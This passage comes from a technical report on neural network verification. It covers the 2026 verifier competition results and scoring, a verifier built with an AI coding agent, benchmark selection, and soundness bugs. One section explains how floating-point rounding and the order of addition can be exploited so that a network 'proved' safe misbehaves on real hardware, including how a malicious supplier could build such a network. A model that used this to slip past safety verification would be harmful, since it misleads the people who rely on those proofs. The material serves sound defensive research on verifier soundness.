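A negative benchmark score counts as zero, and the final score is the sum over all benchmarks. The rescaling gives every benchmark equal weight, regardless of how many instances it has. One answer in the 12-instance benchmark on safety certificates therefore counts 90 times as much as one in the 1,080-instance benchmark on sentence classifiers. A score of 100 on a benchmark means only that no other tool did better on it. α-β-CROWN scored 100 on one benchmark of hard image classifiers by solving 38 of the 60 instances.

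### The 2026 ranking

Eleven teams entered 13 tools. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400:

| Tool | Developer | Score | Solved | "Holds" | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | University of Illinois and partners | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
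| PyRAT | CEA List, France | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | University of Kent | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | Vanderbilt University | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
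| ACT | University of New South Wales | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| nnenum | Stony Brook University | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 |
| Agate | David Shriver | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

α-β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and Vibecheck 92%, well ahead of PyRAT (79%) and NeuralSAT (78%). The same three tools led the extended track, with 600, 574 and 478 points out of 600.

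NeuralSAT missed third place because of penalties. Its 963 correct answers on the sentence classifiers would have earned 89 points and put it just ahead of PyRAT, but 86 penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. Agate finished last largely because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out.

A tool can also raise its total score by entering more benchmarks. Bright supports only ReLU networks with fully connected and convolutional layers, and it entered 11 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 11, it scored 1,000 points and PyRAT scored 995. Someone who wants to verify an ordinary ReLU classifier would learn more from the results on individual benchmarks than from the overall ranking.

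### What changed since 2025

α-β-CROWN also won in 2025, with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600 and 2,575 solved instances, as Kaulen and colleagues report. The rise to 3,164 says little about progress, because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. The scores are no more helpful. α-β-CROWN got 98% of the maximum in both years, but the best tool on each benchmark defines the maximum, so the winner would score about as well in a year when nobody had improved.

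The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so its results allow a rough comparison between the two years. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. It had also come second in 2024, according to George Mason University's *George Mason’s ROARS lab retains its ranking as a leader* (2025). Vibecheck, which overtook it in 2026, was new, and PyRAT had moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU. The organizers had also changed how they checked counterexamples, and NeuralSAT's penalties rose from five to 94. Its fall in the ranking therefore reflects new competitors, new hardware, new problems and stricter checks, but the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

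Individual benchmarks that stay the same from year to year are better for measuring progress. The ACAS Xu problems, described in the previous section, are the clearest example.

### Why the leading tools resemble each other

Kaulen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best tools seemed to be converging on one design, which combines linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. The 2026 results fit that description. The top eight tools all ran on a machine with a GPU, and the three that did not came ninth, eleventh and twelfth.

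NeuralSAT started from the clause learning of SAT solvers and PyRAT from zonotopes, but both now use this design, splitting ReLUs and calculating bounds for many cases at once on a GPU. Bright reimplements published bounding methods in a new programming framework, and its two developers describe it as unfinished. It still averaged 91 points on the benchmarks it entered, so much of the leading tools' strength comes from published methods that others can rebuild.

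Older designs remain competitive on small networks. The tool nnenum, which uses star sets and needs no GPU, solved every instance in the benchmarks on aircraft taxiing and on the remaining life of aircraft equipment.

When competing tools converge on the same bounds, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because an error in a shared idea or library could make them all wrong.

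### Vibecheck: a verifier written by an AI agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to *vibe coding*, in which a developer describes what a program should do and a language model writes it. Vibecheck combines most of the field's methods: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, adjustable slopes like those of α-β-CROWN, and a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that Wehbe and Bak call "maybe new".

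It scored 100 on 15 of the 24 benchmarks and received no penalty in the regular track. It fell furthest behind on traffic signs, where it found 22 counterexamples to α-β-CROWN's 36. It beat NNV and NeuralSAT, which university groups have been developing for years, and finished nine places above nnenum, an earlier tool from the same laboratory.

This is good evidence that an AI agent can turn a field's published methods into a competitive tool very quickly when experts direct it. Conditions were favorable, because Bak is experienced in writing verifiers and helps organize the competition. Earlier competitions had also left public benchmarks and results that an agent could use to test each change automatically. The ranking doesn't show how much the two researchers had to steer the agent, or whether someone without their knowledge could have done the same.

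The competition also doesn't establish that Vibecheck's code is correct. Anyone can check its 1,161 counterexamples by running the network on them, but accepting its 1,947 answers of "holds" requires trusting the program. Other tools reached the same verdict on many of those and nobody refuted any, which is reassuring, but a program with bugs that these benchmarks never trigger would have the same record.

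### How hard are the benchmarks?

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic verifier that Konstantin Kaulen, another of the organizers, entered as a baseline. It first runs an adversarial attack. If that fails, it calculates CROWN bounds, then CROWN bounds with optimized slopes, and gives up if neither proves the property. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran without a GPU, but it still solved 1,551 instances, or 46% of the regular track.

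More than half of these, 823, were sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. On everything else, SuperSimple solved 32% of the instances, compared with 91% for α-β-CROWN. The baseline found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so a simple attack finds most of the counterexamples that any tool finds, and the tools differ mainly in what they can prove.

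One of Kaulen's aims was to expose benchmarks so easy that they no longer separate good tools from basic ones. The malware classifiers are an obvious candidate, since SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 instances, one more than Vibecheck. On a set of small image classifiers, SuperSimple solved 147 instances, and no tool solved more than 152.

Many benchmarks no longer distinguish between the top-ranked tools. α-β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and Vibecheck did the same in ten of those 13. Of the 209 instances that α-β-CROWN left unsolved, 199 came from six image-classification benchmarks. The competition is therefore still hard mainly in perception, although the people who built several of these six benchmarks deliberately picked difficult images.

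Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, who proposed the ReluSplitter benchmark, argue that many existing instances are either too easy or too hard and that the networks lack variety. Their program takes an old instance and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. A simple identity shows how that is possible. If a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is stable, but within that range

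max(0, z) = max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z) + 2,

and both ReLUs on the right can be on or off. The output is the same for every input, yet the verifier now has two neurons to relax or split where it had none.

In 2026 the benchmark contained 120 original and rewritten instances, and the rewritten ones had triple the time limit. SuperSimple solved 52, PyRAT 94 and NeuralSAT 108, so the benchmark did separate the mid-ranked tools. α-β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120. Rewriting a network also makes the problem harder without making it more useful, since nobody would deploy the rewritten network.

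The networks in the traffic sign benchmark use weights and activations restricted to +1 and −1. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and all the points came from counterexamples.

### Filtering, shrinking and tuning

The people who propose benchmarks usually select the instances, and their selection changes what a success rate means. For the vision transformers, the α-β-CROWN team removed images that a strong attack could break or a basic bounding method could easily prove, as Shi and colleagues did when they tested GenBaB. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, the team removed images that CROWN could prove but kept some with counterexamples. SuperSimple relies on CROWN, which partly explains why it proved nothing on either set.

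To build his benchmark of hard image classifiers, Kaulen first ran α-β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and it finished all but 5% of them. He then chose 60 problems so that 30% came from the unfinished ones and another 30% had taken more than 100 seconds. With about six minutes per problem in the competition, α-β-CROWN left 37% of this selection unsolved. The lower success rate is useful for comparing verifiers, but it is a very misleading estimate of how often verification works on such networks.

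Many networks have also become smaller or simpler on their way into the competition:

| Task | Original system | What the tools verify |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification with transformers | Vision transformers | Two models with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters |
| Object detection | YOLOv2, a widely used detector | A version with a much smaller core, for images of 52 by 52 pixels |
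| Finding records in a database | A tree of networks, each choosing the next | One larger network, because many tools can't handle the choice |
| Filtering questions to a chatbot | A language model that encodes the sentence, then a small classifier | Only the small classifier |

Tools can sometimes verify properties of large networks. One benchmark uses VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, and α-β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel. The object-detection benchmark uses a small network built for verification, so even a good result there leaves the full detector unverified.

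Teams may also tune their tools for each benchmark. NNV's developers chose different methods for different problems. The α-β-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately and recommends the main version for any purpose except reproducing the results. NeuralSAT's developers report that they did no tuning. The ranking therefore compares tools run by the people who know them best, and a newcomer with an unfamiliar network may get much worse results from the same software.

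Participants also influence the choice of problems. The α-β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, alone or with others. On one of them, about the stability of a quadrotor's controller, only α-β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything. But proposing benchmarks doesn't seem to have given the team a simple advantage, since the only three on which α-β-CROWN scored below 100 were also among those seven.

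### Answers that nobody can check

For most instances, the organizers don't know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If no tool produces one, every answer of "holds" counts as correct, even without a proof.

Under this scoring, a tool could gain points by guessing. If it estimates that a property holds with probability p, answering "holds" earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 15/16, or about 94%. The real threshold is lower, because a wrong guess loses points only if a competitor finds the counterexample. Guessing "holds" could score well on a benchmark if strong attacks have already removed the violations they could find.

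SobolBox comes close to doing this openly. It samples inputs, searches the most promising areas for a violation, and answers "holds" if the outputs it has found suggest there is none. Its developer says that these answers are unsound. Even so, it scored 100 on two benchmarks and solved 157 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances. The penalty did work on a benchmark of image generators, where two wrong answers outweighed 19 correct ones and reduced its score to zero.

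On the vision transformer benchmark, the organizers credited ACT with proving all 200 properties, while α-β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. On CIFAR-100, however, ACT proved 35 properties and α-β-CROWN proved 127, so ACT was not generally stronger. ACT may have a much better method for bounding these transformers, or it may have reported properties as proved when they were not. The scores can't show which, because the filtering had removed the known counterexamples that might have exposed a mistake, and the α-β-CROWN team warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT's result lowered α-β-CROWN's score on this benchmark to 61.5 but did not change the overall winner.

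### What the organizers plan to change

In 2026, the organizers introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a more expressive query language that they hope will encourage people to propose harder problems. They aim to use it exclusively next year. They also tightened the checks on counterexamples and published their evaluation platform so that teams can test their tools on their own servers before submitting them.

Ladner and colleagues also list ideas that would directly address several of the criticisms: benchmarks that track progress from year to year, less tuning, more rigorous tests of soundness, and the use of known answers where they exist. The 2025 report contained almost the same list, so these improvements are taking longer than changes to file formats. A longer-term goal is to require a proof with every answer of "holds". A separate, simpler program could then check a result like ACT's without anyone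 having to trust the code that produced it, whether a person or an AI agent wrote that code.

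## Tests of whether the verifiers themselves are right

A verifier with a sound algorithm can still report a false property as proved, either because its code has a bug or because computers round numbers. Rounding is the harder problem, since it affects both the verifier and the network.

### How rounding can break a proof

Networks often run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. Just above 16,777,216 (2^24), it can no longer represent odd numbers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Consider a network with one input x, between 0.6 and 1:

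h = max(0, x + 16,777,216)

y = h − 16,777,216

Suppose the property is that y is at least 0.5. In real-number arithmetic y equals x, so the property holds and a verifier can prove it. On 32-bit hardware, rounding in the first addition eliminates x, so y is 0 and the network violates the property for every input in the set, even though the proof is correct for real numbers.

Ordinary training would not produce such a constant, and rounding errors in ordinary networks are far smaller. But an exact verifier will prove a property however small the margin, and even small rounding errors can exceed a small enough margin.

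### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such margins. They attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built, using one network for handwritten digits and one for small color photographs. The attack had three steps:

1. Darken a test image until it is barely safe. The verifier still calls the network robust around this image, but no longer does if the brightness factor falls by another ten-millionth.
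2. Use the verifier to find the permitted image on which the correct class wins by the smallest margin.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel to small patches, keeping those that shrink the margin, until the network gives a different answer.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with five ways of computing the same convolutions in PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library. It worked in 82 of 320 cases:

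| How the network ran | Digits: successes out of 32 | Photographs: successes out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but rounds less accurately. The weights were the same in every row, so whether a "proved" image was safe depended on which routine ran the network. These figures don't estimate how often ordinary verified images fail, because the attack moved each image to the edge of what the verifier could prove. A failed attack also doesn't show that an image was safe, since some attacks failed only because the verifier ran out of time.

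CROWN calculates looser bounds, which acted as a safety margin. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard got around this by designing the network as well as the input. They set one neuron's constant so that, in exact arithmetic, its input could reach zero but never exceed it. The neuron's output was the score for the first class, and the score for the second was fixed at 0.0000001. By CROWN's bounds, the neuron was always off and the second class always won. With rounding, the neuron could switch on just enough to change the answer, and the attack succeeded on all five implementations. Multiplying the scores by ten million would make them look normal.

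In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used rounding errors to build networks whose actual robustness differed from what a complete verifier calculated. Anyone who accepts a model from an untrusted supplier because it passed verification risks accepting such a network.

### Rounding outward, and the order of addition

A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The bounds become slightly looser, but they still contain the exact result. Some bounding tools already do this, and Jia and Rinard suggest extending it to mixed-integer solvers.

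Outward rounding covers the deployed network only if the verifier knows how that network does its sums. Continental (2026), the German car-parts maker, gives an example in 64-bit arithmetic, based on work presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025:

| Order of addition | Computed result | Bounds with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

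CPUs and GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders, and rounding can make the results differ. A verifier that assumes one order can therefore compute bounds that exclude the result a computer gets using another. A malicious designer could build a network that behaves well in the order the verifier assumes and badly in the order the customer's hardware uses. The designer could exploit differences in precision in the same way, because 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit. Continental describes two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that allow for different orders of addition, and presents this approach as the only one that can bound such cases.

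PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness, but in 2026 they limited that promise to CPUs. PyRAT competed on a GPU machine that year, so the promise may not cover its competition results.

Jia and Rinard also consider restricting the values a network can compute. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the computer's error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest hundredth recovers the exact result on any machine. This requires training a network with coarse weights and activations, which is much less studied than ordinary training. A verifier could instead use exact fractions, but this would probably be too slow, and the proof would apply only to a network that also ran in exact arithmetic.

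Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying at a radius of 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999. It would take less work, but they point out that nothing guarantees the numerical error is smaller than the difference between the two radii.

### Hidden counterexamples

Most verifiers begin with an adversarial attack, so when a property is false and a counterexample is easy to find, they can find it before they attempt a proof. Testing whether a verifier will "prove" a false property therefore requires counterexamples that attacks miss. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain such counterexamples.

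For each of ten inputs per network, they chose a point near a corner of the permitted box and trained the network to misclassify that point by a narrow margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. Learning to resist a new attack often undid the defense against earlier ones, so they kept the attacks from the most recent 300 rounds of training and trained on all of them. Finally, they discarded every case in which much stronger attacks found a counterexample.

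Zhou and colleagues' test set contains 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs each. Each counterexample shows that a property is false, so a verifier that reports that property as proved is wrong. The test set also includes ten ordinary problems per network so that developers could not assume every property was false.

The tests revealed a bug that affected both α-β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, each tool wrongly reported that all nine properties held when it split neurons. When they split the input set instead, α-β-CROWN made this error on six properties and NeuralSAT on three. Both tools calculated bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. Its code for *average pooling*, which replaces small windows of an image with their averages, was written only for windows that sit side by side. When the windows were arranged differently,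 it calculated wrong bounds without warning. The library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug.

The version of Marabou from the 2023 competition wrongly reported 29 properties as proved, ten on a network with tanh activations and 19 on two vision transformers. Its developers suspected the way it used Gurobi's solver for quadratic problems, but the exact cause remained unknown. The 2024 version made no such error on the tanh network but no longer supported transformers. PyRAT made no false claims on the networks it supported. DelBugV, a debugging tool, can cut a network that triggers a verifier bug down to the part responsible, but someone must first find such a network.

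Marabou's errors had already affected a competition in 2023, when it reported proving every property in the vision transformer benchmark and no other tool found a counterexample. The organizers later traced the result to problems with the external solver. ACT's perfect score on the same benchmark in 2026 is therefore suspect, though ACT may not have a similar bug. ACT did not enter that year's SoundnessBench, which contained no transformers anyway.

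The 2026 version had 60 problems on two ReLU networks. α-β-CROWN found 45 of the hidden counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39, while SuperSimple's basic attack found none, so the best verifiers can find many violations that a simple attack misses. α-β-CROWN answered 59 of the 60 problems correctly and one incorrectly. The penalty for that error kept it from first place on the benchmark, which its own team had proposed.

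### Formulas with known answers

SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, uses 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 already known to have a solution and 50 known to have none. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables. Manino converts each one into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete.

The network has two outputs. The first reaches 1 if the input satisfies the formula, and the second is positive if any input value is not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so one exists only if the formula has a solution. Unlike SoundnessBench, this benchmark has a known answer for every problem, so it can also catch tools that report violations where none exist.

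In 2026, α-β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 problems right. CORA proved all 50 unsolvable cases and found 49 of the 50 solutions, but gave a wrong or invalid answer on the other one. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong or invalid answers. Ladner and colleagues report these totals but not the causes of the errors. A program with sound bounds might still fail the check if its counterexample had an input of 0.999999 instead of 1.

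### What counts as a counterexample

The competition's error counts depend on which counterexamples the organizers accept. In 2025 they found for the first time that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting outputs that missed a violation by up to a millionth. Kaulen and colleagues report these error counts:

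| Tool | Errors with no tolerance | Errors with a tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

For every tool, the number of extra errors equals the drop in accepted answers of "holds". A difference of a millionth lowered NNV's score from 796.4 to 697.3, which moved it from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum, whose score barely changed.

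A tolerance can make a correct proof count as wrong. The toy network with two inputs has a true maximum of 2, so its output always stays below 2.0000005. But with a tolerance of one millionth, the input (1, 0) counts as a counterexample to that property.

In 2026 the organizers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted set. They then ran the network on that input using a fixed version of the reference software. If the output clearly violated the property, the tool that submitted the counterexample earned its points, and any competing answer of "holds" was marked wrong. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but competing answers of "holds" were also accepted.

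On the toy property, one tool could therefore earn points for the proof and another for the false counterexample. Under the new rule, near misses no longer count against correct proofs, but some still earn points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so the check is reproducible but depends on a particular implementation.

### Wrong answers in 2026

Eight of the 13 tools (all except Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v) gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the regular track:

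| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 on other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
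| α-β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts combine two very different failures. A false "holds" means that the tool reported an unsafe network as safe, while an invalid counterexample is a false alarm or a badly written file. Most of Agate's errors come from the bug that spoiled its counterexamples. On the sentence classifiers, 662 properties were false, and Agate was penalized on 661 problems. The bug can't explain all of Agate's errors, because it was also penalized on 15 of the power-grid problems, where other tools found only six violations and left one problem undecided.

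For some tools, the results narrow down what went wrong. ACT was wrong on three ACAS Xu problems but found 46 of the 47 real violations, so at least two of the three errors must be claims that a true property was false. Its seven errors on distorted digits all concern properties that other tools refuted, so those could be false proofs.

At least 58 of NeuralSAT's 86 errors on the sentence classifiers were on false properties. It may have reported some of these properties as proved, or found real violations but recorded them too imprecisely to satisfy the new input rule. The second explanation is plausible because the same code had only five errors in 2025, but the totals aren't enough to confirm it.

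### Comparing bounds with real runs

A developer can look for bugs in a verifier by comparing its bounds with values from actual runs of the network. Suppose a verifier reports that h1 in the toy network is never above 1.5. Running the network at (1, 1) gives h1 = 2, so the bound is wrong even if the final property is true. The comparison also shows which layer to investigate.

ACT includes a check that runs the network on sampled inputs and tests whether any values fall outside the verifier's bounds. This takes much less time than verification and does not require knowing the correct verification result in advance. But the check can miss a bad bound if none of the sampled inputs crosses it, and it does not catch badly written counterexamples. ACT has made errors despite including this check, so the check does not guarantee correct results.

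### Proofs that another program can check

A *proof certificate* backs up an answer of "holds" by recording why each case is safe. For the toy property "y is at most 2.5", it could look like this:

| Case | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h1 off | y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, then use x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| h1 on, h2 on | y = 2x1, then use x1 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | y = x1 + x2, then use x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

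A separate program checks that the cases cover every possibility, that each line is valid and that the sums are right. The checks don't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or slopes, so the program can be much simpler than the verifier. It can also use exact fractions. If rounding made one of the verifier's slopes slightly worse, the checker just gets a slightly looser bound.

Isac and colleagues published a method in 2022 for producing proofs that can be used to check a verifier's results. Zhou and colleagues point out that it works with one particular verifier and can't test tools that produce no proofs. Ladner and colleagues cite newer work by NeuralSAT's developers on generating and checking proofs, and by Elboher and colleagues on proofs for verifiers that use abstraction.

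The extra work grows with the search, because the certificate must justify every case that the verifier closed, and some image problems need tens of thousands of branches. Each shortcut, such as a learned clause or a cut, also needs a justification that the checker can check. Developers therefore have to change the verifier itself, and those who compete on speed have little reason to do so until the competition requires proofs.

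The checker could have bugs too. Its developers can reduce that risk by proving it correct in a *proof assistant*, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. Users then have to trust the proof assistant and the formal statement of what the checker should do, but not the verifier's much larger code.

Even a perfect checker would accept the proof about the network with the constant 16,777,216, because the property is true in real-number arithmetic. Ruling out the failure on 32-bit hardware would require a proof that accounts for the rounding and order of operations on the machine that runs the network.

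## Proofs about image networks when pixels are perturbed

The size and architecture of perception models make proofs harder but no longer rule them out. The networks are large and often contain layers that exact methods can't handle, which is one reason for leaving these models out of formal verification. Still, α-β-CROWN proved 498 properties on seven image benchmarks in the 2026 competition. Most of the networks in those benchmarks were small, however, and developers had trained many of them to make proofs easier.

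### Why an image is harder than five numbers

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. VGG-16, the largest image classifier in the competition, takes a 224-by-224 color image with 150,528 input values and has about 13.6 million ReLUs.

Splitting the input set is infeasible with so many inputs. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 cases for ACAS Xu and about 10^45,313 for VGG-16. Verifiers for image networks therefore split neurons instead.

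More inputs also make the bounds wider. Suppose a linear bound on a class score has coefficients that average 0.01 in size, and each input can move by 1/255. With five inputs, the bound can move by

0.01 × 5 / 255 ≈ 0.0002,

and with 150,528 inputs it can move by

0.01 × 150,528 / 255 ≈ 5.9.

The wide ranges partly reflect the network's real behavior, because many tiny changes that all push a score in the same direction can add up to a large one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained adversarial examples this way. But wider ranges also leave more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU adds an approximation error that widens the ranges in the next layer.

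Convolution slows this growth in the early layers. A neuron in VGG-16's first layer depends on a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with three color values each, or 27 input values, so its range stays fairly narrow. Changing one pixel affects at most 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in that layer, because the pixel lies in nine patches and the network applies 64 filters to each. Deeper neurons depend on larger parts of the image, so convolution limits the growth less in later layers.

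Memory also limits verification. Linear bound propagation needs one coefficient per input for each neuron it bounds. For a layer of 3.2 million neurons, storing all of these coefficients would take about 1.9 terabytes, while the GPU that α-β-CROWN used had 24 gigabytes. A verifier can reduce this by skipping stable neurons and the many coefficients in early layers that are zero, but both methods help less as the effects of the pixel changes spread through the network.

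The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but about 90% of them belong to three fully connected layers at the end, which contain only 8,192 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues' experiments showed that the number of unstable neurons matters more.

The type of layer matters too. VGG-16 is piecewise linear because it consists of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling. Vision transformers also need bounds for softmax and for products of activations, and these bounds add error even in tiny networks.

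### What the tools proved and refuted

Ladner and colleagues report these results for α-β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | Image size | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected classifiers | 28×28 and 32×32 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 64×64 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 224×224 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 32×32 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
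| Traffic signs | 30×30 to 64×64 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Reduced YOLO (object detection) | 52×52 | 66 | 0 | 6 |

A success rate that combines proofs and counterexamples can be misleading. α-β-CROWN solved 80% of the problems about CIFAR-100 and 84% of the problems about fully connected classifiers. But most of those solutions for fully connected classifiers were counterexamples, even though six of the nine networks had been trained to make proofs easier.

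The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses two ResNets, convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, to sort photographs into 100 classes. The larger one is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard design. About 36 of the 200 problems (18%) had known counterexamples, and α-β-CROWN found 33. Most of the 40 unsolved problems are therefore either true properties that the verifier couldn't prove in 100 seconds or false ones whose counterexamples are hard to find.

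Proofs also take longer to find than counterexamples. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, α-β-CROWN typically found a counterexample in just over a second but needed 20 to 60 seconds for a proof. An attack only has to run the network repeatedly and follow its gradients, so it still works on networks that are much too large to verify.

The VGG-16 properties range from allowing changes to a single randomly chosen pixel to allowing changes to all the input values. α-β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 in 9 to 26 seconds each, but the other three took about 18 minutes each. PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved only the 15 quick ones. Those 15 probably let few pixels change, since small changes leave nearly all the neurons stable. If so, the benchmark shows that a verifier can handle a very large network when the input set is small enough, which is a much weaker result than proving ordinary local robustness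 for a network of that size.

The two vision transformers have about a fiftieth as many parameters as the larger CIFAR-100 network and replace the usual normalization step with a simpler operation, yet α-β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved. The perturbation radius is 1/255, and the models correctly classify only 60% and 62% of unaltered images.

ACT's running times make its 200 claimed proofs on the same benchmark look even more doubtful. It took about one second per problem, including dozens that no other tool solved in 100 seconds. Branch and bound takes longer on harder problems, so ACT must have used a quick calculation for all of them. A bug is a simpler explanation than a new, unusually tight bound, so α-β-CROWN's 123 proofs are a safer measure of what tools can do with these models.

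In the traffic sign networks, most activations jump from −1 to +1 when their input crosses zero. This function is piecewise linear, so exact methods apply in principle. But if a neuron's input can lie on either side of zero, straight-line bounds around the jump are very loose. Attacks also lack useful gradients, because the function is flat everywhere except at the jump. PyRAT found one counterexample, and no other tool except α-β-CROWN and Vibecheck found any.

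The benchmark tests nine images at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently measured in brightness steps. If the results are listed in that order, α-β-CROWN refuted eight of the nine properties at a radius of 3 and every property at a radius of 5 or more. The most accurate of these networks classifies 96% of German test signs correctly, so high accuracy did not ensure even modest robustness.

### When only a few pixels can change

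Some attacks change only a handful of pixels, but by any amount. A box around the image describes this input set badly, because it would have to let every pixel take any value and would then contain every possible image. The verifier has to account for which pixels change. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels in a 28-by-28 image, and about a billion times as many in a 224-by-224 image.

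A linear bound can cover every choice of which pixels to change. Suppose it puts the correct class at least 6.5 points ahead of another class on the original image. The verifier calculates how far each pixel could lower this margin and adds up the largest drops. In a tiny image whose four pixels could lower the margin by 4, 3, 2 and 1, changing two pixels could lower it by 7, which is more than 6.5, so the proof fails.

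Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, divide the problem by which pixels change. If C is one of the two pixels, the largest possible drop is 2 + 4 = 6, which proves every pair containing C. The same reasoning proves every pair containing D. Only the pair A and B remains, and the verifier can recalculate the neurons' ranges with all other pixels fixed, which usually narrows them. If the proof still fails, a mixed-integer solver settles the case.

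In a 28-by-28 image, one such proof about a single pixel covers about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels. The method can also handle groups of pixels together. It uses *covering designs*, which are collections of larger sets chosen so that every small set lies inside at least one. Before starting, it samples cases of different sizes and estimates which plan will take the least time.

Deng and colleagues tested 13 classifiers on images of digits and clothing and on ten color photographs. With five changed pixels, their method verified 87.2% of the candidate problems on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier method. Their method averaged 75 seconds on the fully connected networks and 151 seconds on the convolutional ones. These results are all for very small images.

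### Properties for detection and segmentation

A classifier gives one answer per image, while an object detector proposes many boxes, each with a position, a confidence score and scores for the possible classes. The reduced YOLO network divides a 52-by-52 image into a grid of 13 by 13 cells and proposes five boxes in each cell, 845 in total.

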